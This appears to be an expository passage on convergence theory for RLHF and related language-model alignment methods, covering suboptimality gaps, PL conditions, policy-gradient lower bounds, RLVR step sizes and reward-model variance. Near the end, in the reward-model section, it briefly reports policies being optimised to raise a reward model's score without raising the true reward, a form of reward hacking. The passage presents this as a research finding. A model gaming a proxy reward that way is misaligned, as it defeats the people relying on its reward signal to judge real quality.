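# Asymptotic convergence and finite-sample global guarantees in the theory of language model alignment

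## What do "asymptotic", "finite-sample" and "global" mean in a convergence theorem?

Language model alignment, in the narrow sense used in machine learning, means training a language model to produce responses that people prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the ones they favour. A convergence theorem describes where this training leads. Some theorems guarantee the best possible model after unlimited training. Others bound the distance from the best model after a stated number of steps or human comparisons, and many guarantee only that training stops improving. Researchers call all of these "convergence", so the strength of a result depends on its exact terms.

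### Training on human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses. Finally, they optimise the language model against those scores. OpenAI used this recipe for InstructGPT and, with small differences in data collection, for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

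In the mathematics, the model is a policy π: given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). One prompt and one complete response make up a whole episode, so theorists can treat the task as a single-step decision, called a bandit problem. They usually assume that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

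The function σ is the sigmoid. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. To estimate r, developers choose the reward model r̂ that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)) over pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

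The policy should then earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model at the end of supervised fine-tuning. The KL-regularised objective expresses both aims:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also give the exact optimum,

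π★(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). Its value also has a closed form, which *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses as a training target: for each prompt it is β·log Z(x). Substituting π★ into J shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π★), averaged over prompts.

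Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and β is 0.5. The best policy weights A by 0.9 and B by 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739, so it gives B with probability 0.45 and has value 0.247. The reference policy has value 0.1. A policy that always gives B has reward 1 and a penalty of 1.15, so its value is −0.15. The best policy in these theorems is the one that maximizes J, and a policy that always gives the preferred answer can have a lower J than the reference policy.

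Even though the optimum has a formula, a model still has to be trained towards it, for three reasons. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The true reward is unknown. And a training algorithm cannot set probabilities directly. It adjusts the parameters θ of a neural network, and as a function of θ the objective can have many peaks and flat places.

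### Limits and rates

The quantity that most theorems track is the suboptimality gap, Δ(π) = J★ − J(π), where J★ is the value of the best policy in the class under study. A policy is ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε. An asymptotic theorem about the gap has this form:

For every ε > 0 there exists a time T such that, for all t ≥ T, Δ(π_t) ≤ ε.

The theorem establishes that T exists and gives no way to calculate it. A finite-sample or non-asymptotic theorem supplies a function B in advance:

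For every t ≥ 1, Δ(π_t) ≤ B(t).

The UK AI Security Institute uses "asymptotic guarantee" differently, for a kind of claim made within arguments that a system is safe. In practice, the difference between an asymptotic and a finite-sample guarantee can be enormous. All three gaps below tend to zero, so an asymptotic theorem holds for each of them.

| Gap after t steps | After 100 steps | After a million steps | Steps to reach 0.01 | Steps to reach 0.005 |
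|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−t/10) | 0.000045 | practically 0 | about 46 | about 53 |
| 1/t | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 100 | 200 |
| 1/log t | 0.22 | 0.072 | e^100, about 10^43 | e^200, about 10^87 |

Optimisation theorists call the decay in the top row linear convergence because the gap shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The bottom row also satisfies the definition of convergence, even though no computer will ever take e^100 steps.

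A convergence rate also applies to a particular quantity, such as the objective value or the parameters. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes, citing a result of Nesterov, that gradient descent on smooth convex functions brings the value towards its optimum at a known rate, but the parameters may approach the optimal point arbitrarily slowly. Alignment theorems mostly bound values, and a small gap in value need not mean that the parameters are close to optimal.

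### Stationary points and best policies

Training algorithms follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest. They stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but J can be far below its maximum there. In the two-response example, if we drop the KL penalty and let a single parameter θ set the probability of the better response, p = σ(θ), the objective is p and its gradient is p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 the gradient is about 0.001, so training appears to have finished even though the gap between p and its upper limit of 1 is 0.999.

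Guarantees of small gradients are nevertheless common, because they need so little. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most L as the parameters move. A gradient step of size 1/L then improves the objective by a known amount:

J(θ_{t+1}) ≥ J(θ_t) + ‖∇J(θ_t)‖²/(2L).

The total improvement over a run cannot exceed the initial gap Δ₀. Summing the improvements over T steps therefore shows that, for every T, at least one of the first T parameter settings satisfies ‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2LΔ₀/T. This is a finite-time theorem with an explicit rate, but it doesn't show how close any of these settings is to the best policy.

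A guarantee can also be global but only asymptotic. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, survey results for decision problems with finitely many states and actions and exactly known gradients. In this setting, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the softmax policy gradient method converges to the optimal value as t → ∞, but their result gives no rate. For a modified method, the natural policy gradient, they proved that the gap from the optimal value at step T is at most C/T, where C depends only on the number of actions, the learning rate and the discount on future rewards.

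Both kinds of guarantee can appear in a single paper on alignment. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study SAIL, an algorithm that gathers new comparisons of the model's own responses as it trains. For general differentiable policies, they prove that about ε^(−2) samples suffice to reach an ε-stationary point, but they warn that such a point may not be globally optimal. They bound the gap to the global optimum only after adding a second KL penalty and restricting the policy to a log-linear form, as when training changes only a model's last layer. About ε^(−1)·log(1/ε) samples are then enough.

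| | Limit only | Explicit bound at a finite time |
|---|---|---|
| **Stationary point** | ‖∇J(θ_t)‖ → 0 as t → ∞ | ε-stationary point after about ε^(−2) samples (Wu, Liu and colleagues, general policies) |
| **Best policy (global)** | Δ(π_t) → 0 as t → ∞ (softmax policy gradient, in Cen and Chi) | Δ(π_T) ≤ C/T for every T (natural policy gradient, in Cen and Chi) |

All four cells contain theorems, so "asymptotic" and "global" are independent properties. A "global" result applies only to a particular set of policies and a particular objective. For SAIL, it concerns the best log-linear policy within a bounded set of parameters, judged by an objective that includes the extra penalty. A better policy may lie outside that set.

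### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The usual bridge from a small gradient to a small gap is an inequality that Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, gave it the name now in use, the PL condition. For a maximisation problem it requires a constant μ > 0 that works for every parameter setting. The bridge then takes three lines:

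1. ½‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ μ·Δ(θ) for every θ (the PL condition).
2. ‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε (training has found a nearly flat place).
3. Therefore Δ(θ) ≤ ε²/(2μ).

When ε = 0, the third line implies that every stationary point is a global optimum. Combining this condition with the per-step improvement from the previous section also gives a rate: Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − μ/L)·Δ_t, so Δ_t ≤ (1 − μ/L)^t·Δ₀. Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves the same kind of bound for any step size up to 1/L.

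The condition can hold for curves more complicated than a simple bowl or dome. Karimi and colleagues minimise x² + 3sin²(x), a wavy curve that satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its slope changes at a rate of at most L = 8, so the gap is guaranteed to shrink by at least 1/256 of its current size at each step. At that rate, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction after about 1,180 steps. An actual run may be much faster, since the bound must hold even for the worst starting point.

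The strength of the bound depends on μ. A gradient of 0.01 implies a gap of at most 0.00005 when μ is 1, but at most 0.5 when μ is 0.0001. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second bound is nearly useless. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their work, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) list among the main criticisms that μ can be so small that the linear rate is slower, over any realistic run, than the ordinary rate for convex functions. They add that the condition is hard to verify and that it cannot hold globally for standard neural-network training, which has stationary points that are not optimal.

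For the two-response policy, the ratio of ½‖∇J‖² to the gap is ½p²(1 − p). This goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no single positive μ works for every θ. Restricting the parameters to a bounded region keeps p away from 0 and 1, so a positive μ exists there. This is one reason theorems of this type often assume a bounded set.

### Optimisation steps and human labels

A bound on the number of optimisation steps leaves open how much people have to contribute. Let π̂ be the best policy for the fitted reward r̂, as opposed to the true reward r. The gap after t steps splits into two parts:

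Δ(π_t) = [J★ − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π_t)].

More computation can remove the second bracket, but only more or better human comparisons will shrink the first. In the earlier example, suppose the reward model scores response B at 0.5 when its true reward is 1. Perfect optimisation then produces a policy that gives B with probability 0.23 instead of 0.45, and a gap of about 0.05 remains however long training continues.

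The two counts can be quite separate, as they were for InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained their reward model on 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Comparisons on the same prompt were strongly correlated, which complicates the use of any theorem that assumes independent comparisons. In an online method such as SAIL, the two counts rise together because every step uses new comparisons.

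Since the comparisons are a random sample, a bound on the first bracket cannot hold with certainty: an unlucky sample can mislead any method. A typical statement reads:

For every n and every δ between 0 and 1, the bound Δ(π̂) ≤ C·√(log(1/δ)/n) holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n comparisons.

The theorem's guaranteed sample complexity is the smallest n that brings the right-hand side below ε. If C were 1, guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 with δ = 0.05 would take about 30,000 comparisons. Lowering δ to 0.001 would only raise this to about 69,000, whereas halving the gap would multiply n by four. In real theorems C also depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the responses that the policy being evaluated would give.

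### Which policy the bound describes

Some theorems bound regret, which is the sum of the gaps of all the policies the algorithm used during a run. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of a simple online method over T rounds is at most of order exp(1/β)·d·log(NT/δ). N is the number of candidate preference models, one of which the theorem assumes to be true (the assumption of realisability), and d measures how varied the candidates are. The result covers a wider class of preferences than Bradley–Terry and defines the gap through a game between two policies. For Bradley–Terry itself, they obtain the same dependence on T. Dividing by T gives an average gap that falls roughly as log(T)/T.

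The average gap can be small even when the last policy has a large gap. Suppose the gap is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, and 0 at all other steps. After 1,024 steps, the average gap is 11/1,024, or about 0.01, but the last policy has a gap of 1. Because J is concave in the response probabilities, a mixture that picks one of the 1,024 policies at random for each prompt would have a gap no larger than the average. Running this mixture requires keeping all 1,024 versions of the model, and averaging their parameters instead does not guarantee the same bound.

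A bound on the best iterate, such as one that Cen and Chi report for projected policy gradient, still leaves someone to find out which of the T policies was the good one. Developers normally release a single model from the end of a run, so a last-iterate bound is the kind they can use directly. Such a bound is harder to prove when the method sets two policies against each other, because the policies can circle an equilibrium that only their average approaches. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) both address last-iterate convergence in that setting.

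## How long can training take when success is certain in the limit?

If a training algorithm has the exact reward of every response and can compute the exact gradient, the length of training is just the number of optimisation steps it takes. Theorists have studied this case most closely for softmax policy gradient, which assigns an adjustable score θ(a), called a logit, to each action a and converts the logits into probabilities by π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b)). Language models use the same softmax function to choose each token. The method repeatedly moves the logits along the gradient of the expected reward. Under mild conditions, it is certain to reach the best policy in the limit, but on some problems it needs more steps than any computer could take.

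### Two responses, with rewards 1 and 0

Take the two-response example again without the KL penalty, so that the objective J is simply p, the probability of the better response. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for a one-step problem: its component for action a is π(a)·(r(a) − J). Here that is p(1 − p) for the better response and −p(1 − p) for the worse one. Theorists often replace small steps with gradient flow, a continuous movement along the gradient in which one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps of size η. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two logits, so they rise at the rate 2p(1 − p). It follows that

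dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p is there because the gradient is proportional to the probability of the action. The other is there because a change in the logits hardly alters a probability that is already close to zero. Integrating gives the time needed to climb from p₀ to 1/2:

T = ½·[1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀)] + log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

The natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, it changes each action's logit in proportion to the action's advantage, r(a) − J, without the factor π(a) of the ordinary policy gradient. The log-odds then rise at a constant rate of 1, and only the logarithm in the formula for T remains.

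| Starting probability p₀ | Time to reach 1/2, ordinary gradient | Time to reach 1/2, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 | 13.8 |

A starting probability of one in a million can easily arise in text. If a correct answer depends on 20 successive choices and the model gets each one right half the time, it produces the whole answer with probability 2^(−20), or about 10^(−6).

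The ordinary gradient is also slow when the probability of success is close to 1. Raising that probability from 1/2 to 0.99 takes another 54 units of time, and raising it from 1/2 to 0.999 takes 506, because its distance from 1 eventually shrinks like 1/(2t).

### A limit, a rate and a lower bound

The limit theorem for softmax policy gradient in Cen and Chi's survey comes from Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. It applies to problems with many successive decisions. In such a problem, called a Markov decision process, the policy picks an action in each of a finite set S of states. The action brings a reward and leads to another state. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, so about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter; this number is the effective horizon. The gradient for action a in state s is

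d(s)·π(a|s)·A(s,a)/(1 − γ),

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits the state. The advantage A(s,a) is the value of taking action a there minus the value of following the policy.

Their proof works by contradiction. With a small enough step size and a positive chance of starting in every state, gradient ascent never lowers the value of any state. The values are also bounded, so they converge. Suppose they converge to something less than the optimum. Some action then keeps a positive advantage in the limit, and since the gradient tends to zero, the probability of that action must too. A softmax probability can tend to zero only if some logits diverge, and the hardest part of the proof shows that gradient ascent cannot make them diverge in the way a suboptimal limit requires. The proof does not establish how quickly the values approach the optimum. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured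 that convergence is exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

Mei and colleagues then found a rate. In the one-step case, their main tool is a weaker relative of the PL condition:

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a★)·Δ,

where a★ is the best action and Δ is the suboptimality gap. Let c be the smallest probability that a★ receives at any point in training. The rate follows in three steps:

1. For rewards between 0 and 1, a step of size 2/5 improves J by at least ‖∇J‖²/5.
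2. Therefore Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t − c²Δ_t²/5.
3. Dividing by Δ_t·Δ_{t+1} gives 1/Δ_{t+1} ≥ 1/Δ_t + c²/5, so Δ_t ≤ 5/(c²t).

The improvement in the second step is proportional to Δ_t², so the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/t. Under the PL condition, the improvement would be proportional to Δ_t, and the gap would shrink exponentially. Mei and colleagues also prove that once t is large, the gap is at least m²/(6t), where m is the difference between the best and second-best rewards, so this method cannot improve on the 1/t rate.

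The bound is useful only if c, the lowest probability of a★ during training, is positive. This follows from the limit theorem, because the probability of a★ is positive at every finite step and tends to 1, but the argument doesn't give the size of c. If training starts from equal probabilities for K actions, c is at least 1/K, and the bound becomes 5K²/t. That is reassuring for ten actions, but if each action is a text of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, K is about 10^47 and the bound is about 5 × 10^94/t.

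The bound can also greatly overestimate the number of steps needed. In the two-response example with p₀ = 10^(−6), it guarantees a gap of 1/2 only after 10^13 steps, whereas the exact calculation gives about 1.25 million steps of size 2/5.

With three actions, the probability of the best one can fall before it rises. Mei and colleagues used rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 iterations to escape from the second-best action. At first, both good actions have a large advantage over the average reward, but the one with the higher probability gains faster. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is near 0.9, so the best action's advantage is only about 0.1. Its update is that advantage multiplied by its very small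 probability, so it gains slowly.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, extended this kind of trap into a chain. For every γ between 0.96 and 1 and every sufficiently large number of states |S|, they construct a problem on which softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

iterations to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the usual shorthand this is |S|^(2^Ω(1/(1−γ))), where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The conditions look favourable. The gradients are exact, training starts equally often in every state, the initial policy is uniform, and no state has more than three actions. The state space is large, however: |S| must be at least a constant times (1 − γ)^(−6), which is already 244 million at γ = 0.96.

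In most of the chain's main states, one action ends the episode for a reward of about 0.5. The best action leads along the chain to a reward near 1, but only if the policy already acts well in the states that follow. Until it does, the best action is worth less than stopping, so the exact gradient lowers its probability. By the time the best action becomes worthwhile, its probability is so small that the gradient barely raises it. Li and colleagues show that the learning time at each state grows at least as fast as the 1.5 power of the learning time two states earlier. Ignoring constant factors, if one state took 1,000 steps, the state two further along would take at least about 32,000, and the next three at the same spacing would take at least 5.6 million, 13 billion and 1.5 × 10^15.

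The three results are consistent. The number of steps in the bound of Mei and colleagues is proportional to 1/c², with other factors that are polynomial in the size of the problem. On the chains of Li and colleagues, 1/c² must therefore be at least as large as the lower bound, up to those factors. The gap still tends to zero and is at most a constant divided by t, but the constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

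The lower bound requires a long effective horizon, so it doesn't transfer directly to alignment theory that treats a complete response as one action. In the two-response example, training time grows only in proportion to 1/p₀. Text length can still increase training time, because p₀ can shrink exponentially with the number of choices a good response requires.

### Regularisation and the natural gradient

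One remedy is to penalise small probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues add a log barrier to the objective, which in a one-step problem with K actions is (λ/K)·Σ_a log π(a). The gradient for action a becomes

π(a)·A(a) + λ·(1/K − π(a)).

The second term stays close to λ/K even when π(a) is nearly zero. If the gradient is small enough, any action with a positive advantage must therefore have a probability of at least 1/(2K). This rules out poor stationary points where a good action has almost no probability, so a small gradient again implies a small gap, up to a bias proportional to λ.

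For multi-step problems, they set λ in proportion to the target accuracy ε and prove that one of the first T policies is ε-optimal once

T ≥ 320·|S|²·|A|²·D² / ((1 − γ)^6·ε²).

|A| is the number of actions, and D is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there. Their C/T bound for the exact natural gradient implies that, with a large enough step size, 2/((1 − γ)²·ε) steps are enough, whatever the number of states or actions. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the log-barrier bound is about 1.3 × 10^15 steps and the natural-gradient bound is 2,000. A polynomial bound can evidently be as impractical as an exponential one.

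A more common choice is to reward the policy's entropy, with a coefficient τ. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap in the regularised objective then shrinks exponentially, but the exponent contains the smallest probability that any action receives. The policy also converges to probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), which still give some weight to worse actions. To remove this bias, they propose turning off the regularisation after a first stage, whose length they bound by a multiple of e^(1/τ).

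These methods behave very differently in the two-response example when p starts at 10^(−6). The table uses values of τ and λ for which the two regularised policies end up almost identical.

| Method | Rate of change of the log-odds | Time to reach p = 1/2 | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 2p(1 − p) | 500,013 | 1 |
| Entropy, τ = 1/3 | 2p(1 − p)·(1 − τ·log-odds) | about 95,000 | 0.953 |
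| Log barrier, λ = 0.1 | 2p(1 − p) + λ(1 − 2p) | about 111 | 0.952 |
| Natural gradient | 1 | 13.8 | 1 |

Entropy speeds up the start by a factor of only about five, because its effect is still multiplied by p. The log barrier adds a push that remains even when p is small. The KL penalty used in alignment slows training that starts from the reference policy, because it pulls the policy back towards that starting point. With β = 0.05, the time rises slightly, to about 528,000.

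The fastest methods in theory are hard to use on language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the natural gradient impractical at this scale because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that matrix has about 5 × 10^19 entries. They also say that entropy regularisation often brings no noticeable improvement in language generation, where the number of possible outputs is so large. Li and colleagues are more optimistic about practical relatives of the natural gradient, such as the widely used PPO, and think their lower bound partly explains why these work better than the plain method. But the bound of 2/((1 − γ)²·ε) is proved for the exact natural gradient, not for these relatives.

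Analyses with exact gradients also leave out the sampling needed to find the good response. At p = 10^(−6), a batch of 1,000 sampled responses has a 99.9% chance of containing no success. Sampling can even reverse the ranking of the methods. *Small steps no more* (2025), a later paper by Mei and other researchers, describes how the natural gradient with a constant learning rate can settle on a bad action after a few unlucky draws and never sample the others again. Suppose there are two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the learning rate is 1, and the method uses the standard estimate, which divides an observed reward by the probability of the action. Each time the method draws the worse action, that action's log-odds rise by at least 0.5. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives a chance of about 24% that the method draws the worse action at every step.

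### Rewards from an automatic checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is close to the case where the reward is known. A program checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Suk and Duan analyse how the success rate J on a single prompt changes during this training in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2026, revised May 2026).

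They compare two averages of the vector ∇log π(y|x): g⁺ over the correct responses and g⁻ over the incorrect ones, each weighted by the model's own probabilities. They call the difference g⁺ − g⁻ the Gradient Gap. It is related to the ordinary gradient by

∇J = J(1 − J)·(g⁺ − g⁻).

The gradient is therefore small both when the model almost always succeeds and when it almost always fails. Suk and Duan remark that earlier convergence theorems for post-training focus on bounding the gradient's norm, which is weaker than bounding the improvement in reward.

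Let each update move the parameters by η_k·w_k, where w_k is a direction of length at most 1, and let a_k = w_k·(g⁺ − g⁻) measure how well that direction agrees with the Gradient Gap. Suppose ∇log π(y|x) has length at most G and changes at a rate of at most L as the parameters move. For steps no larger than 1/(2√L), Suk and Duan prove that the log-odds of success, ℓ_k = log(J_k/(1 − J_k)), satisfy

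|ℓ_{k+1} − ℓ_k − a_k·η_k| ≤ (L + 8G²)·η_k².

If η_k is also at most a_k/(2(L + 8G²)), the error on the right is no more than half of a_k·η_k. Every step then raises the log-odds by at least a_k·η_k/2. Writing M_K for the sum of the positive a_k·η_k over the first K steps, they obtain

J_K ≥ J₀ / (J₀ + (1 − J₀)·exp(−M_K/2)).

A model that starts at a success rate of 20% is guaranteed to reach 95% once M_K is about 8.7. How many steps this takes depends on how fast M_K grows. In the two-response example, the Gradient Gap has length √2 at every p, so steps of a fixed length in its direction would raise the log-odds steadily. But ordinary gradient steps have a length proportional to p(1 − p), so M_K grows about as slowly as the success rate did in the original calculation. The theorem's formula is explicit, but M_K depends on the course of training, much as c does in the bound of Mei and colleagues.

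If the agreement a_k never falls below some positive a, a suitable fixed step size does give a rate:

1 − J_K ≤ ((1 − J₀)/J₀)·exp(−a·η·K/2).

With G = L = 1, a = 0.1 and the largest step this result allows, going from 20% to 95% takes at most about 15,800 steps. Training can also stall if M_K stays bounded and the sum of the squared step sizes is small enough, because the log-odds can then rise by only a limited amount in total. If that limit is 3, for example, a model that starts at 20% never gets above about 83%.

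### Step sizes that are too large

The fixed-step guarantee requires small steps. Suk and Duan prove that on some problems, with a fixed step size between 60a/(L + G²) and 1/(2√(L + G²)), the success rate falls at every step, down to zero, even though every update agrees with the Gradient Gap. They explain this by the second-order effect of a step, which depends on how much the step's effect varies among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones. A language model can usually be wrong in a huge number of different ways. A large step can lower the log-probability of incorrect responses on average and still raise some of them so much that their total probability grows.

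The boundary between convergence and collapse has been described as a sharp threshold, but it is sharp only in how it scales with a, G and L. In the problems the collapse theorem covers, the smallest step proven to cause collapse is between 540 and 960 times the largest step with guaranteed convergence, and neither result applies in between.

When Suk and Duan treat a response as a sequence of tokens, the safe step size becomes proportional to a·(1 − J)/T, where T is the typical response length. GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It also divides by response length, which agrees with the theory. But its effective step exceeds the safe one by a factor of about √(J/(1 − J)), which is 3 at a success rate of 90% and 10 at 99%. Suk and Duan hypothesize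 that these larger steps may be why training sometimes levels off below 100%. Their collapse theorem doesn't establish this, because the factor 1 − J plays no role in the failing example.

They also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on three sets of mathematics problems, one of grade-school word problems and two drawn from competitions. In all three runs, accuracy rose with the accumulated agreement M roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers estimated M from each run's own gradients and success rates, so the results support the relation between M and accuracy but don't predict how many steps a new run will need. The theorem also concerns one prompt at a time, whereas an update that helps with one problem can be useless or harmful for another.

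*Small steps no more* proves, as its main theorem, that softmax policy gradient with sampled rewards converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant learning rate. This is compatible with the collapse result because the steps in the collapse theorem have a fixed length, while the updates here shrink as the policy approaches certainty about an action. After drawing action a and observing reward R, the algorithm changes θ(a) by η·(1 − π(a))·R, and the factor 1 − π(a) causes the shrinking.

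This shrinking also prevents the algorithm from settling on one action too early. Suppose it drew only action i from some point on. The remaining probability, 1 − π(i), would then have a finite sum over time, so all the logits would stay bounded. Bounded logits would keep every action's probability above some positive number, so the algorithm would keep drawing every action, which contradicts the assumption. The algorithm therefore draws at least two actions infinitely often. When there are only two, the average update always favours the better one, and the proof shows that this effect eventually overcomes the noise.

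The theorem concerns the limit and assumes that each action has its own logit and that no two actions have the same average reward. RLVR violates the second assumption if whole responses are the actions, since every correct response has a reward of 1. The researchers believe that the result holds without this assumption, but they do not prove it.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In RLHF, a reward model replaces the checker, and developers usually judge it by accuracy, which is how often it ranks two responses in the right order. Razin and colleagues show that an accurate reward model can still make training very slow. Training speed depends on the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses drawn from the current policy.

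If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, a reward model that scores them 0.501 and 0.500 ranks them correctly but makes gradient flow 1,000 times slower than the true rewards would. Raising the probability of the better response from 1/2 to 0.99 takes 54,000 units of time instead of 54. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but it would not help if the reward model separated only responses that the policy almost never gives, because the scores of the likely responses would remain nearly equal.

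Their main theorem covers any language model that chooses tokens through a softmax, trained by gradient flow on a KL-regularised objective. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

V^(−1/3).

The bound holds for both the reward model's own scores and the true reward. It scales as V^(−1/3), so reducing V by a factor of 1,000 raises the guaranteed minimum time by a factor of 10. The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Because a small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, which prevents this. The actual time can be far longer than the bound. In the two-response example with p = 10^(−6), V is about 10^(−6) and V^(−1/3) is 100, while the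 climb to 1/2 takes 500,000 units of time.

For policies with a separate logit for every response, they also prove that a more accurate reward model can make training slower. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly makes it rise quickly. The second works because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. Another theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy being trained, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses but similar scores to another's.

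Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgement and called its scores the true reward. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using several reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. Five of these were trained on different mixtures of preference data. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

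| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% |
| Perfect rankings, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the reward model that ranked responses perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from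 only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general.

The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall, because the policy kept changing in ways that raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. In a second set of experiments, with publicly available reward models, the model whose scores had the highest variance for every policy produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in the true reward.

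## Why is a global finite-time guarantee harder to prove with human feedback?

The first convergence guarantee for reinforcement learning from comparisons was asymptotic, and a finite-time guarantee followed a year later. Both required strong assumptions about how people choose. Later work on RLHF relaxes some of these assumptions, but each time one is relaxed, a step in the usual proof of global convergence no longer works.

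### From an asymptotic rate to a finite-time bound

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting in which an algorithm runs two policies at a time. Each produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a person picks the better one. The researchers assume that a trajectory's utility is the sum of fixed rewards for its steps. They also assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is 1/2 plus the difference between their utilities. They use this linear rule instead of the Bradley–Terry sigmoid.

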